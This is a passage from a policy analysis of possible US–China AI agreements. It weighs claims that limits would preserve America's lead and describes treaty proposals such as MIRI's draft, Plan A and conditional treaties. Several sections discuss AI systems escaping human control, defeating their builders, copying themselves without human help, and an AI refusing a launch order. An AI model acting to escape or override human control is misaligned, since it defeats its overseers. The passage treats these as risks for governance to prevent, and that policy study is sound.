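Bessent makes the case from inside the US government. On 14 May 2026, during the Beijing summit, he told CNBC that the two countries would write a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that he said the talks were possible "because we are in the lead" and doubted they would be happening if China had that lead. According to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*, he also said the United States would apply its own best practices and values to AI and then "roll those out to the world".

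By November Bessent sounded more guarded. He told his New York audience that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times. Ten days later he called the lead of American laboratories the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were already using. In these remarks he treats the lead as what makes an agreement possible, but he doesn't claim that an agreement would preserve it. He relies on American companies and chip restrictions to do that.

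Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, now heads the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. He published *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* in Townhall on the same day as Bessent's May interview, soon after meeting Communist Party advisers and laboratory directors in Beijing. Beall proposes a *competition floor*, below which the two countries would coordinate on shared dangers and above which they would compete without restraint. He places only the use of AI as a weapon and "runaway AI", meaning systems that escape human control, below the floor. Market share, models, chips and standards are all above it, and he wants export controls to tighten. He asked the summit only for one sentence in a joint statement acknowledging shared risk, and for one official on each side with the power to work out the rest.

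Rob Maness, a retired Air Force colonel who wrote nuclear war plans and later ran for the Senate, explicitly invokes peace through strength in Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026). He wants the United States to lead in AI and credibly threaten to sabotage another country's reckless superintelligence project. He would also negotiate red lines with China that bar any AI system from authorising a strategic attack by itself or directing strikes on nuclear command and warning systems. The two countries would share crisis communications and standards for testing models. He opposes any demand that America freeze frontier development "while China scales".

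Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and Grace Werner wrote for the same political audience a year earlier, but they are much less confident about America's lead. Their paper, *America First Meets Safety First* (2025), argues that export controls have slowed China's progress but can only delay its getting very powerful AI, because China has enough skilled engineers and Washington cannot keep it short of computing power forever. They also expect each tenfold increase in computing power to bring much less than a tenfold improvement, so America can't count on outspending China to stay safe. They recommend vigorous competition alongside an agreement on catastrophic risks, and they appeal to Trump's inaugural promise to be a peacemaker and his preference for one-to-one deals.

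Several opinion pieces in conservative outlets make similar appeals to Trump. Jason Hausenloy, an independent AI safety researcher, opens RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025) with Trump's hopes for a Nobel Peace Prize. He wants America to compete hard in ordinary AI while making sure nobody builds superintelligence, and suggests Trump could threaten cyberattacks on data centres that broke the rule. The Washington Examiner's *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, written before Xi's September visit, recalls that Trump "literally wrote the book on the art of the deal" and asks him for a strong international agreement to end the "reckless competition". In the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Trump Can Totally Reshape AI Race During China Visit. Here's How*, Patrick Dugan, another independent researcher, calls American policy a "trump card" and predicts that China's leaders "will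 love the Big Beautiful Treaty". He says the treaty will help them win the victory over themselves, wording very close to the last lines of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

These writers' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of them drew on one another's ideas or advice. Hausenloy takes his distinction between ordinary AI and superintelligence from Beall's testimony to Congress, and Brundage and Werner thank him for comments on their draft. In *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson reaches a similar conclusion without flattering Trump. He calls for the kind of strategic doctrine and arms control that stabilised the Cold War, and dismisses about half of Trump's public statements as bluffs.

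Fewer people make the full argument that limits would preserve America's lead than the slogans suggest. Beall and Maness expect America to win by competing, Brundage and Werner think lasting dominance is unattainable, and Hausenloy and Dugan mostly appeal to Trump's interest in his place in history. The people who come closest to arguing that restraint itself protects the lead want the United States to regulate its own companies. The scholar writing in The Conversation argues that a slower American industry would also slow China's, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* supports that with estimates.

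People who favour a deal from a position of strength make three separate claims, often together. The first is that narrow limits on shared dangers would leave competition over markets, chips and models untouched. The second, sometimes only implied, is that a freeze agreed while America is ahead would keep it ahead. The third is that American strength got China to negotiate. A single agreement could not both leave competition untouched and guarantee America's lead, because China could overtake America if it were free to compete.

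### Whether limits on shared dangers leave the competition alone

Beall's competition floor depends on three premises:

1. Some dangers of AI would harm both countries, whichever country's model caused them.
2. The two governments can limit those dangers without changing how their AI capabilities compare.
3. They can negotiate about those dangers without also bargaining over chips.

If all of these are true, the United States can accept the limits and compete as hard as before. The conclusion is false if a safety measure helps one country's developers more than the other's, or if Beijing will discuss safety only in exchange for chips.

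Few people on either side dispute that a pandemic or a rogue AI system could cross borders. There is also some evidence that the two governments can negotiate over safety separately from chips. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and kept export controls out of the discussion. Xi agreed to it within the week. In November the Commerce Department tightened the chip rules just before the Shenzhen summit, and the summit went ahead. But the alert system requires Beijing to give up almost nothing, whereas a limit that slowed Chinese companies would give Xi a much better reason to ask for chips in return.

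It is harder to show that safety measures don't affect the two countries' relative capability. Pre-release testing is a good test case, since it sounds purely protective and both governments seem ready to discuss it. Scott Singer, who co-directs work on Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, proposes it as the place to start in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), and compares it to crash-testing cars before they go on sale.

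To create a common test of whether a model can break into computer systems, American and Chinese officials would first have to decide which results count as dangerous. They would then need test problems, such as programs with hidden flaws, and a way to grade the model's attempts automatically. They would also need methods for drawing out everything the model can do, because a model that fails when testers simply ask it a question may succeed with better tools and more time.

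The test problems and the methods for drawing out a model's abilities would help anyone building a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks repeatedly and receives a reward when it succeeds, so a large set of automatically graded hacking problems could serve as training material. ChinaTalk lists training on the same environments and specialised datasets, at lower cost, as one of the ways Chinese laboratories stay close behind American ones. A test result alone can also help, because if an American laboratory reports that its new model can do something no earlier model could, Chinese engineers learn that it is possible and worth attempting.

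For this reason, Singer would restrict what the two sides exchange. Neither side should explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. They could still compare how they organise red teams, the groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Those exclusions would protect American methods but also reduce what Washington would get. If a Chinese laboratory reported that its model was safe, American officials would have trouble judging the report without knowing how hard the testers had tried to make the model misbehave.

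Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, told Semafor in May that a dialogue would probably involve intellectual property theft. Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was more open to the idea but wanted to see details first, and Senator James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported the administration's approach. Blumenthal's worry is reasonable for test problems and methods, but China may gain less from American testing secrets than he supposes because it can already run such tests itself. Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests for extreme risks, and Singer reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the lab's results similar to his company's.

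Testing could also favour the United States. Chinese developers learn partly from American models after release, so a rule that delayed each release by months would give them less to learn from. ChinaTalk offers a hypothetical in which learning from American models is worth six months to China. If American laboratories held their models back for an extra six months, China would lose about six months of fresh material, and the gap between each side's best models might hardly change. Pre-release testing could therefore help either country, depending on what the two countries shared and how long the testing took. Either way, it would affect the contest that Beall wants to leave alone. Beall puts "standards" above the floor, among the things to fight over, so American negotiators would have to separate safety standards from standards that help sell American products.

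Military uses pose a harder problem. Kevin Werbach, who teaches legal studies at the Wharton School, agrees that the two countries share an interest in preventing accidents and misuse by terrorists. But in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (2025), he points out that many dangerous uses of AI are also valuable to armies and spies. A government that fears AI-designed cyberattacks may want to carry out its own, and he expects neither country to give up that ability. Beall runs into this problem with Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws. He calls it a national security capability, and the Pentagon would want to keep such a capability. Bessent's narrower goal of keeping such models from non-state actors avoids this problem because it leaves both governments free to use them.

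The United States and China could warn each other about a runaway AI system without slowing their own development, but preventing one might mean restricting models that help to build their successors. Developers value that automation because it speeds up their work, so restricting it would directly affect the competition for better models. Brundage and Werner concede that competition and cooperation on AI are "deeply intertwined" and that governments can't sort the technology into a separate category for each. They answer that nuclear technology was just as mixed, and that Washington and Moscow competed to sell reactors abroad while they cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons.

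Beall's best reply to people who distrust Beijing is that a shared threat can hold an agreement together "even when there is no trust". This is true when each country would want to keep its commitments whatever the other did. China gains from keeping its strongest models away from terrorists even if America is careless with its own. A government whose AI agents had accidentally broken into foreign power stations would have good reason to say so quickly, because silence could make the break-in look like an attack. The Center for American Progress also grants that mistrust makes the talks look foolish, but thinks not trying would be far more foolish.

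The same reply does not work for a limit on training as long as each government believes that a stronger model would benefit it. Each would then gain by cheating while the other complied, and fear of terrorists would not remove the temptation. It would disappear only if both governments came to believe that the forbidden model would endanger its maker. Hausenloy argues this about superintelligence, warning that the AI systems themselves might win an uncontrolled race. The competition floor is therefore a good argument for emergency channels and for keeping models from terrorists, but a poor one for compute limits, including the "compute thresholds" that Maness wants treaties to cover.

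### Whether a freeze would lock in the lead

The argument for a freeze is that American models are ahead, a freeze would hold each country's developers at their present level, and nothing outside the freeze would let China make up the difference, so America would stay ahead for as long as the freeze lasted. If both countries complied, the conclusion would follow almost by definition. It would be false if China advanced in secret, if Chinese spies stole existing American models, or if the gains from using AI in factories and armed forces mattered more than the gap between the best models. The argument would also be irrelevant if China refused to sign.

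China would probably refuse a freeze, because its negotiators can calculate that it would set China back far more than today's gap suggests. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones. Without a freeze, Chinese developers could expect to match today's best American models by the middle of 2027. A five-year freeze starting now would forbid them to do so until the end of 2031. The American lead would grow from about seven months to more than sixty, even though neither country would train anything better in the meantime. An American audience might find this attractive.

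Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, writing in the legal journal Lawfare, accept that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place (Salib 2026, *How to Make an AI Deal With China*). They want Washington to be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. In September, before anyone had offered China a freeze, Chinese experts told the state-owned Global Times that Americans who wanted to slow down and Americans who refused to stop shared the aim of containing China (Qi 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*).

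Beall heard something similar in Beijing, although he was proposing much less than a freeze. He told a Chinese counterpart that even after the Cuban Missile Crisis, Washington and Moscow had needed more than ten years to learn to coordinate on nuclear weapons. The counterpart answered that this "did not end well" for the Soviets. Americans tend to remember Cold War arms control as a success for both sides, but the counterpart associated it with the collapse of the Soviet Union.

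Beijing would find a common ceiling easier to accept than a freeze at unequal levels, which would preserve America's lead and so give China a strong reason to refuse. If both countries could build up to the same level and no further, China could hope to catch up. The American lead below that level would then shrink, as critics of a treaty already complain, which makes a common ceiling hard to sell as a way to stay ahead. Hausenloy's ban on superintelligence is a common ceiling, and he makes no promise about who would lead beneath it.

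Maness cites the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international ownership, and says it failed because the country that was ahead would not give up its superiority on a promise. The United States did insist on keeping its bombs until controls were in place, but Maness omits that the Soviet Union rejected the plan, which would have stopped Soviet scientists from building a bomb while America still had some. The example is at least as good a warning that a rival may reject a treaty that would keep it behind.

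Advocates of a freeze could reply that China might accept one that left it seven months behind if its leaders expected the gap to widen otherwise. Chinese leaders might also want something other than equality. Brundage and Werner propose that Washington reassure Beijing that it does not mean to use AI to undermine the Communist Party's authority, and Dugan thinks that the Party wants stability and fears superintelligence more than it desires it. The freeze could also be temporary, so that China would give up a year or two of progress but not its hopes of leading.

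These replies make a freeze more plausible but weaken the promise of lasting dominance, because a temporary freeze would preserve the lead only temporarily. It is also hard to reassure China while publicly promoting the agreement as a way to keep it behind, since Chinese officials can follow the American debate. On whether the gap is widening, The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* estimates that it is only two to three months and shrinking. That is much lower than ChinaTalk's estimate, but a Chinese official who believed it would see no reason to settle for second place. The same article argues that AI has no single threshold beyond which one country gains a decisive or permanent advantage, so even a successful freeze might preserve less power than its supporters expect.

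The best evidence that restraint can coexist with a lead is about how Chinese laboratories follow American ones, not about a treaty. ChinaTalk compares the Chinese laboratories to cyclists who ride close behind a leader to save energy. They copy efficiency gains that American companies have already proved, train on the outputs of American models and read American researchers' blog posts. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without these advantages. If American companies slowed down, Chinese laboratories would lose some of these advantages and slow down too.

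On this reasoning, American limits on compute or automated research would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it, and longer delays before release might widen the gap. If that is right, the United States could regulate its own companies without waiting for China. This supports restraint but removes one reason to negotiate a freeze, because an unequal freeze would require Beijing's consent to something Washington might largely achieve alone, at least for a while.

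It is also unclear how large a lead would satisfy Americans. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before any slowdown how big it would need to be. Nobody had a clear answer, and Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, infers from current policies that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". She thinks the demand to get ahead first could become a permanent argument against regulation. Qian was asking about a slowdown in the United States alone, but a bilateral freeze would face the same obstacle, since American leaders will never want to freeze their lead if it never feels large enough.

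### Whether American strength brought China to the table

Beall states the claim most directly. He says the Geneva talks of May 2024 "produced nothing because there was no leverage", and that by May 2026 there was some. Everyone he met in Beijing could name the American policies that worried them, including Pax Silica (a programme to secure chip and AI supply chains with allies), the Genesis Mission (which applies AI to government science) and a White House directive against distillation. His hosts complained about export controls and limits on renting chips, then asked to move the conversation from competition to managing risk, and Beall concludes that the pressure is working.

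The argument is that China would not negotiate seriously when America lacked leverage, that it wants to talk now that America has gained leverage, and that nothing else has changed that would explain the shift. The conclusion would be false if China had made comparable commitments before the pressure increased, or if it had some other reason to talk.

Beall is right that the Geneva talks ended without a commitment from either government. But six months later in Lima, before Pax Silica or the Genesis Mission existed, Xi joined Biden in affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Beall might answer that Biden's chip controls gave America leverage in Lima, but they dated from 2022, so America would have had that leverage in Geneva too, and a lack of it could not explain why those talks failed.

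He could also fairly object that the Lima statement was only a sentence, and an easy one for Beijing to agree to. It doesn't show that China would have accepted anything more demanding. But Beall asked Trump to bring home a single sentence from Beijing in 2026, along with an official on each side to continue the work. By that standard, Biden's dealings with China in 2024 did produce something.

The timing also fits poorly with Bessent's version. If the American lead makes China willing to talk, China should have been more willing when the lead was larger. Brundage and Werner wrote in April 2025 that the gap had narrowed substantially in recent years, and NDTV reported in September 2026 that China had kept narrowing it despite the chip restrictions. Yet the dialogue became more regular over the same period. The size of the lead may still have mattered, but other causes would have had to outweigh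 its decline.

Singer explains the failure in Geneva and the better prospects in 2026 differently. Like McGuire, he says that American technical experts and Chinese diplomats talked past each other in Geneva. Since then, he argues, China has invested more in AI safety and begun to take the worst dangers seriously. In his account, this change in China, more than American pressure, is the reason to try again, though he opposes trading chips for safety promises as firmly as Beall does.

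Mythos fits both explanations, which makes them hard to separate. A Chinese official could worry both about what terrorists might do with a model like this American one, which finds flaws in every major operating system, and about what the United States might do with it. Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to the model, Semafor noted, citing The New York Times, so Beijing had reason to worry about American use too. Beall's meetings don't settle the matter, since people who feared either American power or AI itself might complain about export controls and then ask to talk about risk.

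China also had leverage. According to NDTV, Trump and Xi agreed a truce in 2025 in which Beijing guaranteed supplies of rare earths and Washington reduced tariffs. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks as a State Department official, told NDTV that leaders on both sides have to weigh AI against every other issue between them, from rare earths to the war in Iran. Xi may have agreed to an AI dialogue partly because it was a small concession in a larger bargain.

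American control over chips also gives Trump less leverage than Beall suggests when he cites the inputs China needs. Bessent acknowledged in November that Chinese companies were placing few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip they could still buy with a licence, while they tried to build their own supply. He thought they were probably many years behind. If so, the chip controls do hurt China, but Beijing seems willing to accept some harm to escape them.

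The more modest claim that strength makes it easier for an American president to talk still stands. A president who believes his country is ahead may worry less about being cheated, and one who has just tightened chip controls can answer critics who accuse him of weakness. This could explain Washington's willingness to meet, but not Beijing's. Strength doesn't make a president more willing to make concessions, though. When Trump accepted the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

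A better test of Beall's theory would be whether Beijing commits to a concession, such as letting outsiders test a Chinese frontier model before its release. By early December 2026, it had not publicly done so.

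## The case for a mutual halt because neither country would win

McGuire, Amodei, Bessent and Beall all want the United States to stay ahead of China, and they disagree mainly about what to negotiate and when. Some researchers think the first country to build superintelligence would probably lose by doing so, whichever country it was. They want both governments to stop before either builds it, and several of them would give up America's lead to make that possible.

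### Why a race could defeat its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two assumptions that people who want to race already make. One is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, which would have to include the power to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. The other is that governments act rationally, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do. Katzke and Futerman argue, without claiming that either assumption is true, that anyone who accepts both should refuse to race because of three dangers.

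The first danger is war. If Chinese leaders believed that an American project was about to make their nuclear weapons useless, they would see it as a threat to China's survival. They might risk a limited attack with cyberweapons or conventional missiles on data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a similar reaction, but they hope the threat of sabotage will discourage racing even without a treaty.

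Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war:

- China might not realise what was at stake, but then there would be no rival to race against.
- The United States might hide the project, but it would be hard to conceal the construction, electricity use and hiring.
- China might hold back because it thought it could win, but in such a close race American developers would have no months to spare for safety.

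Espionage makes the problem worse, because if China can steal the American model, the United States will have funded China's progress, and if it can't, an attack becomes more attractive. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which the players who were behind regularly resorted to military action, but this is weak evidence because players in a game don't face real retaliation.

The second danger is losing control of the system. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely that is in general, but they point out that an AI system able to defeat every foreign army could also defeat the country that built it. They add that a decisive advantage would probably require a very sudden jump in capability, because a gradual rise would give rivals time to copy the work or interfere with it. After a sudden jump, safety methods that worked on weaker models might fail, and engineers would have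 little time to find new ones. Competition would also draw people and compute away from safety research.

The third danger is a coup at home, which could happen even if the United States wins and keeps control. A company, a project leader or a part of the security services would then have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies. Congress and voters would also have had little chance to set conditions, because the project would have been quick and secret. This weakens the argument that the race defends liberal democracy.

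All three dangers grow with the power that superintelligence is expected to give a country. If it were worth no more than a better fighter jet, China wouldn't risk a war to stop it, the country that built it could survive losing control of it, and its owners couldn't use it to overthrow a government. When American officials say that victory would be decisive, they give Beijing more reason to prevent it.

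Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a *trust dilemma*, in which each country prefers restraint as long as the other shows restraint too. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each country gains by cheating whatever the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, their explanation requires the racer to get 2 and the other country 0, although their table reverses these two numbers.

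Suppose a government thinks its rival will comply with probability *p*. It can expect 10*p* points from restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. Restraint is better when *p* is above one-ninth, or about 11 percent, so even poor inspections might be good enough.

But these points are only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on the 2 points assigned to winning alone. A government that valued winning alone at 9 points would need to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival would comply. Above 10 points, it would cheat even if it were certain of the rival's compliance, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma after all. The argument therefore works only on leaders who believe that winning would be bad for the winner. It wouldn't persuade a president who trusts his engineers to control superintelligence and trusts himself with the power it would bring.

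Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that fear of losing control may not be enough to stop a country from building advanced AI. In their example, American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of their own system and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they hold back. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build the system. A treaty that cut the chance of China building one from 20 percent to 5 percent would reverse that decision.

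Katzke and Futerman envisage a treaty that would cover only superintelligence projects. They expect arms control for AI in general to fail because AI's military and civilian uses look alike, which is much the same reason Dodge and Hochberg give. They think a superintelligence project would be easier to recognise, because it would need the very largest data centres and no part of the economy would yet depend on it. They concede that cheaper or more widely dispersed training would make such a project harder to recognise.

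### A draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit whose co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Four MIRI researchers have drafted a treaty to prevent that in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Unlike Katzke and Futerman, they take a position on loss of control. Developers can't directly give a model its goals or reliably predict how it will behave in new situations, and the MIRI researchers don't expect them to solve these problems in time. They want a halt that could last decades.

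Under Article I, each country promises not to build superintelligence or let anyone in its territory build it, and not to obstruct reasonable efforts to stop countries outside the treaty. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It also treats any unauthorised work beyond the treaty's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove a developer's intentions.

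Article III gives most of the power to an Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China. The Council acts by consensus, and either country can veto the decisions of a technical body that manages the details. In an emergency, the head of that body can change the limits for 30 days without waiting for the Council. Other countries can join the treaty and perhaps, later, the Council. The researchers suggest that Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, follow the rules through a side arrangement, much as it accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

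Article IV limits the number of calculations that developers may use to train a new model.

| Calculations in training | Rule | What it takes to get there |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring | About a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing | Up to two years on the same 16 chips |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden, apart from special exemptions | About three hours on 100,000 such chips |

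The upper limit of 10²⁴ calculations is low by present standards. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as many, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, from August of that year, took about five times as many. Biden's reporting threshold was a hundred times higher than the limit. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. Companies could keep running those models but use no more than 10²³ calculations to train them further. The strongest chatbots in use when the treaty took effect might therefore remain the strongest for years.

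Articles V to VII cover chips. Within 120 days, every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Large data centres could stay in place, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely. The technical body would track new chips from the factory, and the Council could cap yearly production. Inspectors would monitor what the chips were doing, and operators would have to switch off any that inspectors couldn't check.

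Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, and Article IX would have American and Chinese officials interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The MIRI researchers say they dislike restricting research but see no alternative. They cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could do with 10²² calculations what now takes 10²⁴, and 16 unmonitored chips could perform 10²² calculations in a week. A US ban on publishing such research might also violate the First Amendment. The nearest precedent is the secrecy that American law imposes on nuclear weapons research, and the government dropped the 1979 case that might have settled whether that secrecy is constitutional.

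Enforcement would begin with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and could escalate to disrupting a forbidden project. Concentrating chips in known places would make them easier to disable if a country kept breaking the rules. These measures might work against a small country, but against China or the United States the last resort would be to attack a nuclear power's data centres, which is the kind of conflict the treaty is meant to prevent. Katzke and Futerman worry less about enforcement because they think fear of such a conflict might be enough to keep both countries honest.

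### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, also wants a deal with China, but it thinks people can only delay superintelligence until the world is ready, not prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a forecast, describes American and Chinese action that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

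*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a scenario partly written by the post's author, Scott Alexander. In the late 2020s, an American president decides that nobody can control AI while the race continues, and offers China joint regulation. China accepts because it shares the fear of disaster and is losing the race, so "an enforced tie would be in their favor". The two countries track down the world's chips and move them into data centres that both can audit.

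The plan includes two pauses. In the first, which hardlyworking1 describes in *Executive summary*, both countries stop training new models soon after the deal while they negotiate the rules. Companies then resume training on condition that they publish their algorithms, and from the early 2030s they build stronger models under a limit that the two governments raise together.

The second pause comes in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the most brilliant humans. Developers keep these systems in sealed data centres and use them for research, including on how to make stronger AI safe. Around 2040, if people are confident that the systems share human aims, they give the systems the final say over powers such as launching nuclear weapons, while human governments continue to set policy. Nobody builds superintelligence until after that. Alexander says he chose 2040 partly for the sake of the story,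 and that waiting until 2100 would be fine if the AI systems advised it.

Giving AI power over nuclear launches would conflict with the Lima statement and with Xi's repeated calls for human control, because an AI system could refuse a president's order to launch.

Alexander gives several reasons not to halt for longer. Treaties collapse, and chips and algorithms keep improving until a small laboratory could build something dangerous. A country could also cheat. The scenario assumes that inspectors would find 98.5 percent of existing chips and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

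MIRI would restrict research on better algorithms, while the AI Futures Project's Plan A would make companies publish it. Publication would stop either country from gaining a secret lead through better methods, but it would also give those methods to anyone running a secret project.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman reports that the scenario's individual authors put the chance of Plan A happening at 3 to 15 percent. They also put the chance that the deal breaks down or is badly weakened in its first decade, roughly the time the plan needs, at about 48 percent. Friedman mainly objects that two countries can both fear runaway AI without having a bargain that both want to keep. The scenario assumes that America makes only good decisions, so it can't show how a real president would accept a tie.

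### When limits would begin and end

In 2025, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a lighter *conditional treaty*, which would leave most development alone until there was evidence of danger. AI developers above a compute threshold would have to undergo audits, and a network of national AI safety institutes could stop a project if it found the risks unacceptable. Governments could also write triggers into the treaty, such as a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help. A government that doubts the danger would give up little by signing, because the limits would apply only if the danger appeared.

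The MIRI researchers reply that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. A test might detect a forbidden ability only after the developer had trained the model, and governments would then have to control every use of it and any further training. Companies would also have reasons to argue that their models had not quite reached the trigger. These are serious weaknesses, but a conditional treaty is probably easier to sign than a decades-long ban and could prepare the inspectors that a ban would need.

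Ending a halt is as difficult as starting one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews earlier nuclear, biological, naval and environmental treaties and finds that none defines when it has achieved its purpose and can end. Most instead specify how a country may leave.

Exit terms affect whether governments sign. A government's view of AI could change within a year or two, so it will hesitate to accept limits in a treaty it can't leave, and if it feels trapped later it may cheat. But if leaving is easy, each country has to prepare for the other's withdrawal, and the treaty gives it less security.

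Finke considers several ways to end or loosen a halt, and each has a weakness. A fixed end date would let companies spend the last years preparing to race again. An expert council could decide when AI is safe, but governments may not want to be bound by its judgment. A period without serious AI accidents would be easy to observe, but it would be weak evidence about the safety of stronger models, and anyone who wanted to prolong the halt could do so by causing an accident.

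The MIRI draft would keep its limits until the science had improved. Its suggested conditions for lifting them include a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), agreement among experts that the methods work, and a single development project under worldwide supervision. Finke instead recommends a five-year treaty, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for loosening the limits. If the countries couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it.

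These designs favour different countries when Washington and Beijing disagree. Either government could veto a higher training limit under the MIRI draft, so the limits would stay until both agreed to raise them. Finke's terms require both governments to agree to an extension, so either could let the treaty lapse. A country that feared permanent second place would prefer Finke's terms, while one that feared a sudden return to racing would prefer MIRI's.

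Finke would also let a country leave after an extraordinary event, with four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. He imagines a country outside the treaty that has acquired the chips and begun to build. But the United States and China would already have data centres. If either gave notice, it could plan its next model during the four months and begin training as soon as the notice period ended.

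### Objections and replies

The most basic objection to a halt is that nobody has shown the danger to be real. The MIRI researchers cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Most did not put the chance that high. The MIRI researchers reply that nuclear power regulators act on far smaller risks. The comparison is imperfect, since engineers can use tests and past accidents to estimate how likely a reactor is to fail, while the survey's percentages are opinions about something that doesn't exist yet. Katzke and Futerman's warning about war doesn't rely on these estimates, but it assumes that superintelligence would determine who dominates the world, which is equally unproven.

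A halt would also sacrifice benefits. Under MIRI's draft, people could keep using existing models, and research on specific uses such as drug discovery could continue, but they would lose whatever stronger general models might have done for them. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, and Alexander suggests that Plan A's slower path could still bring a cure for cancer by 2035. Such promises depend on the assumption that AI is about to transform the economy. If it is not, there is much less to fear, and the delay would sacrifice some benefits for nothing. Alexander accepts this, saying he is "wrong about everything" if AI brings only a few useful innovations in the 2040s.

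Others fear what governments would do with the power to enforce a ban. MIRI's draft would let them track chips, inspect private training data and question scientists, and it would give an authoritarian government a veto over AI research in democracies. The researchers admit that governments could abuse these powers, but think it would be worse to leave superintelligence in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. They suggest narrow legal authority and transparency as safeguards. These could help in the United States, but it is hard to see how they would restrain Beijing at home.

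A ban might also reward whoever breaks it. The MIRI researchers concede that leaders might one day have to choose between accepting the risk of a secret foreign project and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves. The research restrictions are partly meant to make that choice less likely, because anyone cheating with few chips would also have to discover better methods alone. Plan A gives up that protection and relies on there being few hidden chips.

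### What would happen to America's lead

The MIRI researchers acknowledge that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". American companies could keep running their stronger models for a while, but they couldn't build on that advantage, and China would have an equal vote on what came next. The researchers don't think the lead would provide much safety anyway. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Even if both countries paused, developers elsewhere would catch up in a couple of years, so the researchers want the treaty to cover the whole world.

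Plan A depends on the United States giving up its lead, because equal footing is one of China's reasons to sign. Under the plan, the two governments also restrict AI-driven economic growth to zones that both can monitor, so that neither country grows fast enough to overpower the other.

None of these proposals argues that a treaty would preserve America's lead, and under the MIRI and Plan A versions that claim would be false. The MIRI researchers welcome supporters who care more about unemployment or war than about rogue AI, so they might work with people who want to beat China, but they couldn't honestly tell them that the treaty would keep America ahead. Plan A's supporters couldn't either, and Beijing would also hear a promise of American dominance while Washington was offering it parity.

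Katzke and Futerman could accept a modest version of the argument that limits would preserve America's lead. They say the United States can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence, so a president could tell voters that American companies would go on competing in ordinary AI. They would have more trouble with a promise of lasting military superiority. Amodei hopes that democracies could turn such superiority into an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed, and Katzke and Futerman quote this as the kind of statement that gives China and Russia reason to fear an American project.

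## What China says it wants, and how its strategists read arms control

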